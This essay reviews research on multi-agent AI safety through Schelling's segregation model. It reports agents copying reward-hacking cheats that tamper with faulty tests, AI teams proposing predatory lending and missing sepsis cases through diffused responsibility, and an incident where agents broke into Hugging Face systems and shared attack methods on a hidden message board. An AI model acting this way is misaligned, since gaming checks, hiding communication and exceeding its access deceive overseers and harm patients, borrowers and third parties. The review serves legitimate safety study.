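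De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum. A better model may read the list of opinions more accurately, and so follow it more closely when it has no other basis for choosing. It may also make better use of any available evidence. This would reconcile the findings, but nobody has yet tested it by varying both model quality and the availability of evidence in the same experiment.

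Even recent models differ greatly in how much their peers sway them. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, assigned ten agents firm positions for or against subsidies for electric vehicles and surveyed them over 20 rounds. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side in all five models, so repeated questioning alone didn't make the agents drift. When the agents read one another's statements, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still formed two separate camps, but only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended on the side where they started. The study defines an agent as "aligned" if it keeps to its assigned position, so one that changes its mind after hearing a good argument counts as drifting.

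### Agreeing on a word

In the naming game, agents meet only in pairs and never see what the whole group is doing. Two agents drawn at random each choose a word. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including both players' choices, and the prompt doesn't mention a larger group.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters. With three of the four models, the whole group used the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move.

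They traced this collective bias in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M, played by Llama 3.1 70B. On its first move, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch. By the third move, its reactions to the two letters were no longer symmetrical. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 85% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, agents now chose M 56% of the time. They then met M more often, which gave them more successful rounds with it to remember.

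A group that has settled on one letter can still switch to the other if enough agents insist on it. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any agents insisting on the other.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that such conventions are spontaneous. They described the game to 14 models, and most gave answers that identified it as a coordination game in which a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Agreement may therefore reflect what the models had read about such games. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the prompts described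 a game with a single partner. If each agent had stuck to its first successful word, different pairs would have stuck to different words and the group would never have agreed. Knowing the game also isn't enough to work out which word should win. The critique makes the agreement less surprising, but it doesn't explain the collective bias, which differs from one model to another. The training data may still cause the lopsided reactions that produce this bias.

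Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the same game to study what happens as groups grow, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They tested four models on 11 pairs of socially loaded words. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 histories. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing either word after each history, then used these probabilities to simulate the groups.

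Interaction between agents could amplify a preference, create one or reverse one. Llama agents that initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than that lean would suggest. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African" but usually settled on "African". A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen and Phi converged on "her", and those on GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his", although single agents from all four models had nearly the same preferences.

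Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 0.599 in a group of 3, 0.720 in a group of 10, 0.981 in a group of 100 and 1.00 in a group of 1,000. A word can take over a small group because it happens to win the first few encounters. These chance wins average out in a large group, so a slight asymmetry in how agents react to their histories determines the result. The size at which the outcome became certain varied from 2 agents to about 10,000, but large Llama groups never agreed when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

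Flint and colleagues define collective misalignment as a gap between what agents prefer at the start and what the group settles on. They state that this gap is internal to the game and doesn't directly correspond to misalignment with human values, and they make no claim about which word a group should choose. The preferences are somewhat artificial, because the prompt asks the model to predict what "Player 1" will do. The results show that testing an agent with an empty memory is not enough to reveal how a group will behave. The simulated groups' behavior followed entirely from the responses of a single model, but discovering it required both testing that model after many different histories and simulating the interaction.

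### Copying a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. The study counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules, which came from outside the group, to make the faulty test pass.

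When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission automatically labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabeled record in which only one of six teammates had cheated, so they weren't conforming to a majority. Vaid considers two explanations, that agents take the record as permission and that they learn a method from it. The effect of labels supports the first. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. But that is still high, and when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them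 cheated anyway. A method alone had a smaller effect. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments with planted records, because it relies on how neighbors happened to behave. Some agents may also have cheated because they saw honest work fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest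 teammates fail, and none did after seeing an empty record. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Warnings reduced cheating, especially early on. In networks where the honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, cheating was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In teams, a warning reduced cheating to 20% when the record had no labels, but 82% still cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted. Seeing an accepted cheat could also affect later work. Among agents who had seen one, 70% cheated on their next problem even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

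Whether agents copy cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the Opus 5.5 result may not hold in other settings.

The agents that copied cheats were individually aligned only in the narrow sense that they rarely broke the rule when working alone with the basic instructions. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. The same sentence explains why 33% of team members cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. A developer could therefore have found this weakness by testing one agent, but only with a prompt that included the sentence. Vaid recommends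 that developers evaluating new models also show agents the graded work of others.

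## The argument from Schelling's model to AI safety

Many AI safety researchers draw the same conclusion from findings like these. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each agent behaves acceptably when developers test it alone.
2. Each agent's choices change the situation that other agents face.
3. The group can therefore settle in a state that no agent sought and that is bad by some stated standard.
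4. So testing agents one at a time cannot establish that the group is safe.

The argument works well against a test that puts an agent in a few ordinary situations, but less well against one that covers the situations other agents would create. Schelling could work out what his residents would do together because he knew each resident's rule and the rules of movement. Knowing only that each resident was fairly tolerant would not have been enough. Flint and colleagues likewise had to record a model's response to every possible history before they could simulate a group. To build the broader test, a developer has to find out what situations other agents would create, which will often mean running the group.

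Researchers have to set the standard in the third step before the agents act. Großmann (2026) warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure if people infer it from any harmful outcome after the fact. A related objection is that truly aligned agents would foresee a bad group outcome and avoid it, so a bad outcome only shows that they weren't aligned. This objection makes the argument fail by definition, but the practical conclusion still holds because a developer couldn't confirm this kind of alignment by testing one agent alone.

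### Who makes the argument and who cites Schelling

Pierucci and colleagues make the argument and also cite the segregation model, in a single sentence. They use it as an early example of generating a large-scale pattern from explicit local rules, and propose doing the same for AI. Researchers would choose a group-level risk, state the local rules that might produce it, run agents under those rules, look for changes that suppress it, and compare the results with deployed systems. The comparison is essential because a simulation shows only that the rules could produce the pattern. Schelling's model has the same limit as an explanation of segregation in real cities.

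Other prominent versions of the argument don't use the model. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents can come into conflict even if each is aligned with its own user, because the users' interests may diverge. They add that errors acceptable in one agent may compound in a network. The only work by Schelling they cite is *The Strategy of Conflict*, his book on bargaining and deterrence. Similarly, the AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* recommends his *Arms and Influence*. Großmann argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned, and never mentions Schelling. De Marzo and colleagues write that individual alignment does not guarantee collective safety, and base their theory on a model of magnets. So the AI safety argument doesn't depend on Schelling's model, even if the model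 is a good way to explain it.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, treat the problem mathematically. They call an agent unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from a dangerous set, and conclude that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. To give an example that isn't theirs, suppose one agent writes files but never runs them, and another runs every file in a folder that contains only harmless ones. Each is safe alone, but if they share the folder, the second may run a dangerous program written by the first. Franco and Gershenson also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is safe even on its own. These results concern what is possible in principle, so they don't indicate how often real teams fail.

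### Agents working together

Experiments in which agents do a job together provide better evidence, because researchers can give the same job to a single agent and compare the results. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports this comparison for ten consulting projects and two software tasks.

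Each consulting project was based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In the team version, agents with roles such as cost analyst or web-search intern emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the roles and had to simulate the discussion itself. A language model then graded each proposal for business value and ethics. The ethical standard was the constitution that Anthropic publishes and trains its Claude models to follow. In the software tasks, a project manager divided the work among coders, and the researchers ran the finished program on new data.

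One client was a bank that wanted higher profits from consumer loans. In a blog post, Shen and colleagues report that a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programs instead. A team of agents running on the same model proposed targeting customers in low-income zip codes with 18-month loans and automatic refinancing offers. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, and the team scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

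The table shows the average difference between teams and single agents on the same scales, for Opus 4.1 and its successor Opus 4.5. A negative number means teams scored lower.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Recommending news | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Treating sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

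Single agents refused more often, and refusals earned high ethics scores, but this explains only part of the gap. On the original seven-point scale, Opus 4.1's single agents scored 2.92 points higher than its teams in consulting, and 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues left out refusals. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical, with an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

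However, the gap nearly disappeared for Opus 4.5 on two of the three kinds of task. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini's agents had trouble sending emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic cases, a model's good behavior doesn't carry over to a team. From the transcripts, they suggest that ethical concerns got lost when the work was divided. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering what the whole plan would do.

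*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated this explanation with Opus 4.1 and four newer Claude models. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

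Each team had a project manager and eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who had tested Mythos Preview only on the news task would have had no warning about the sepsis task.

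Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. On average, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' did. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviors statistically account for 84% of the gap. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

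Experiments that changed how the teams worked give more direct evidence. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better but not for every model. The most reliable remedy was to name a safety lead and have the project manager write a document of safety requirements. This brought teams up to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but left a gap of 8 points for Opus 4.6 on the news task. The document seems to have made coders more cautious without making them more likely to test the program.

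Agents that serve different people can also do badly together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that groups did worse in four settings when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. For example, Opus 5 agents sharing a computing budget completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for a single coordinator.

### Whether AI agents sort themselves

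Schelling's residents affect one another by moving, while most of these AI cases involve imitation, shared resources or divided responsibility. The analogy can survive this difference because the argument only requires agents to change one another's situations, but such a broad analogy limits what we can learn from the model. Tipping and growing clusters depend on feedback, in which one choice makes similar choices more likely. The conformity experiments have this feedback, but the sepsis task doesn't seem to need it. There can be a gap in responsibility as soon as the manager divides the work, even if one coder's silence doesn't make the others more likely to stay silent.

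A closer parallel would be AI systems that prefer their own kind. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested for this in *AI–AI bias* (2025) by having language models choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the one described by a language model. This resembles a resident's preference for like neighbors, but each test was a single choice. The agents had no neighborhoods or lasting partners, so the experiment couldn't show whether sorting would follow.

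Of these experiments, the one with consulting teams came closest to showing sorting. According to Shen and colleagues, when some agents refused to take part or raised ethical concerns, others stopped emailing them and kept working with those who cooperated. The objectors then had less influence on the proposal. The other agents may have avoided them for holding up the work rather than for being different. The transcripts also don't establish whether one exclusion led to another, as one move leads to another in Schelling's model.

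### Mild preferences and bad outcomes

Schelling's residents have mild preferences, but that doesn't make them aligned with integration, because a resident who wants half their neighbors to be like them already wants some of the similarity that the final board provides. A critic could therefore say that the model shows how interaction magnifies a small fault in the agents, and doesn't show that faultless agents can produce a bad result. The best reply from within the Schelling literature is Pancs and Vriend's finding that even residents who like an even mix best can end up segregated. Those residents still prefer being in the majority to being in the minority, though, so the finding only partly answers the objection.

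The AI evidence has the same weakness. Großmann accepts the argument but acknowledges that none of the studies he cites, including those by De Marzo and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In Vaid's experiments, a few agents cheated even when working alone. But developers don't have perfectly aligned agents to deploy. If agents with small faults can pass individual tests and then do serious harm together, the argument matters in practice, even if "individually aligned" is too generous a description of them.

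Schelling's residents are also usually content at the end, so calling the outcome bad requires a standard from outside the model, such as the value of integration to society. For AI teams, the relevant standard comes from the people they serve, whether or not the agents are satisfied with their work. This makes it easier to see why a bad group outcome matters, but someone still has to choose the standard. The sepsis teams that missed more cases also spent less, which was the other goal in their instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between the two goals as the right one. That is a reasonable judgment about the task when a missed case is fatal, but the teams' results don't establish it.

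### Agents that plan, talk and share a model

Unlike Schelling's residents, language-model agents can plan and talk, so they might foresee a bad outcome and agree to avoid it. The results so far are mixed. A group chat partly closed the sepsis gap for two models. Paliskara and colleagues also simulated a fully booked clinic in which each patient had their own agent, and the agents had to find room for urgent cases. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases when agents couldn't message one another and 69.5% when they could. All the agents could read shared patient notes, so messages may have added work without adding much information.

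Talking can also help agents misbehave. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents set up a hidden message board and shared methods of attack. One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The case therefore shows that communication can make misconduct worse, but it doesn't show that contact alone made well-behaved agents misbehave.

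Another difference is that AI agents are often copies of one model. Schelling's bounded-neighborhood model depends on residents having different limits, so that they leave one after another. If they all had the same limit, nobody would leave until the mix reached it, and then everyone would want to leave at once. Anderson warns of a similar problem in AI, where a situation that causes one copy to misbehave may cause many others to do the same. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. But copies are also easier to study, since researchers can learn a lot about the whole group from one model's responses.

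Using copies of one model doesn't remove the social problem. In the team experiments, all the agents in a team ran on the same model, and it was enough for them to have different jobs and see different parts of the problem. This suggests that misalignment can emerge from social dynamics without the differences in personality, values or even cognitive capacities that *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) described as necessary.

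### Changing the rules of interaction

People who build a system of agents can decide who talks to whom, what each agent sees and who has the final say. Pierucci and colleagues see this as an opportunity to prevent harm, and it makes the AI problem easier than Schelling's in one respect. His caps and travel limits changed the outcome without changing anyone's preferences, but a city can't easily impose such rules on its residents.

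*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents act can greatly alter a group's decisions, even if they all have instructions to follow the same norms. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues want researchers to study groups of agents as governed systems and to draw on the rules and sanctions that human societies use to manage shared resources.

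The remedies that have worked so far are specific. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single coordinator achieved. When agents shared a computing budget, adding a team lead helped at every team size, but the largest teams still did worse than a single coordinator.

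These remedies are harder to apply when agents belong to different people. A company can make one of its own agents the safety lead for its team, but it can't give that agent authority over a customer's or competitor's agents. The owner of a shared platform can still set some rules. One of the effective measures in *Worse Together* was a check that made an agent read its peers' messages before committing to an action.
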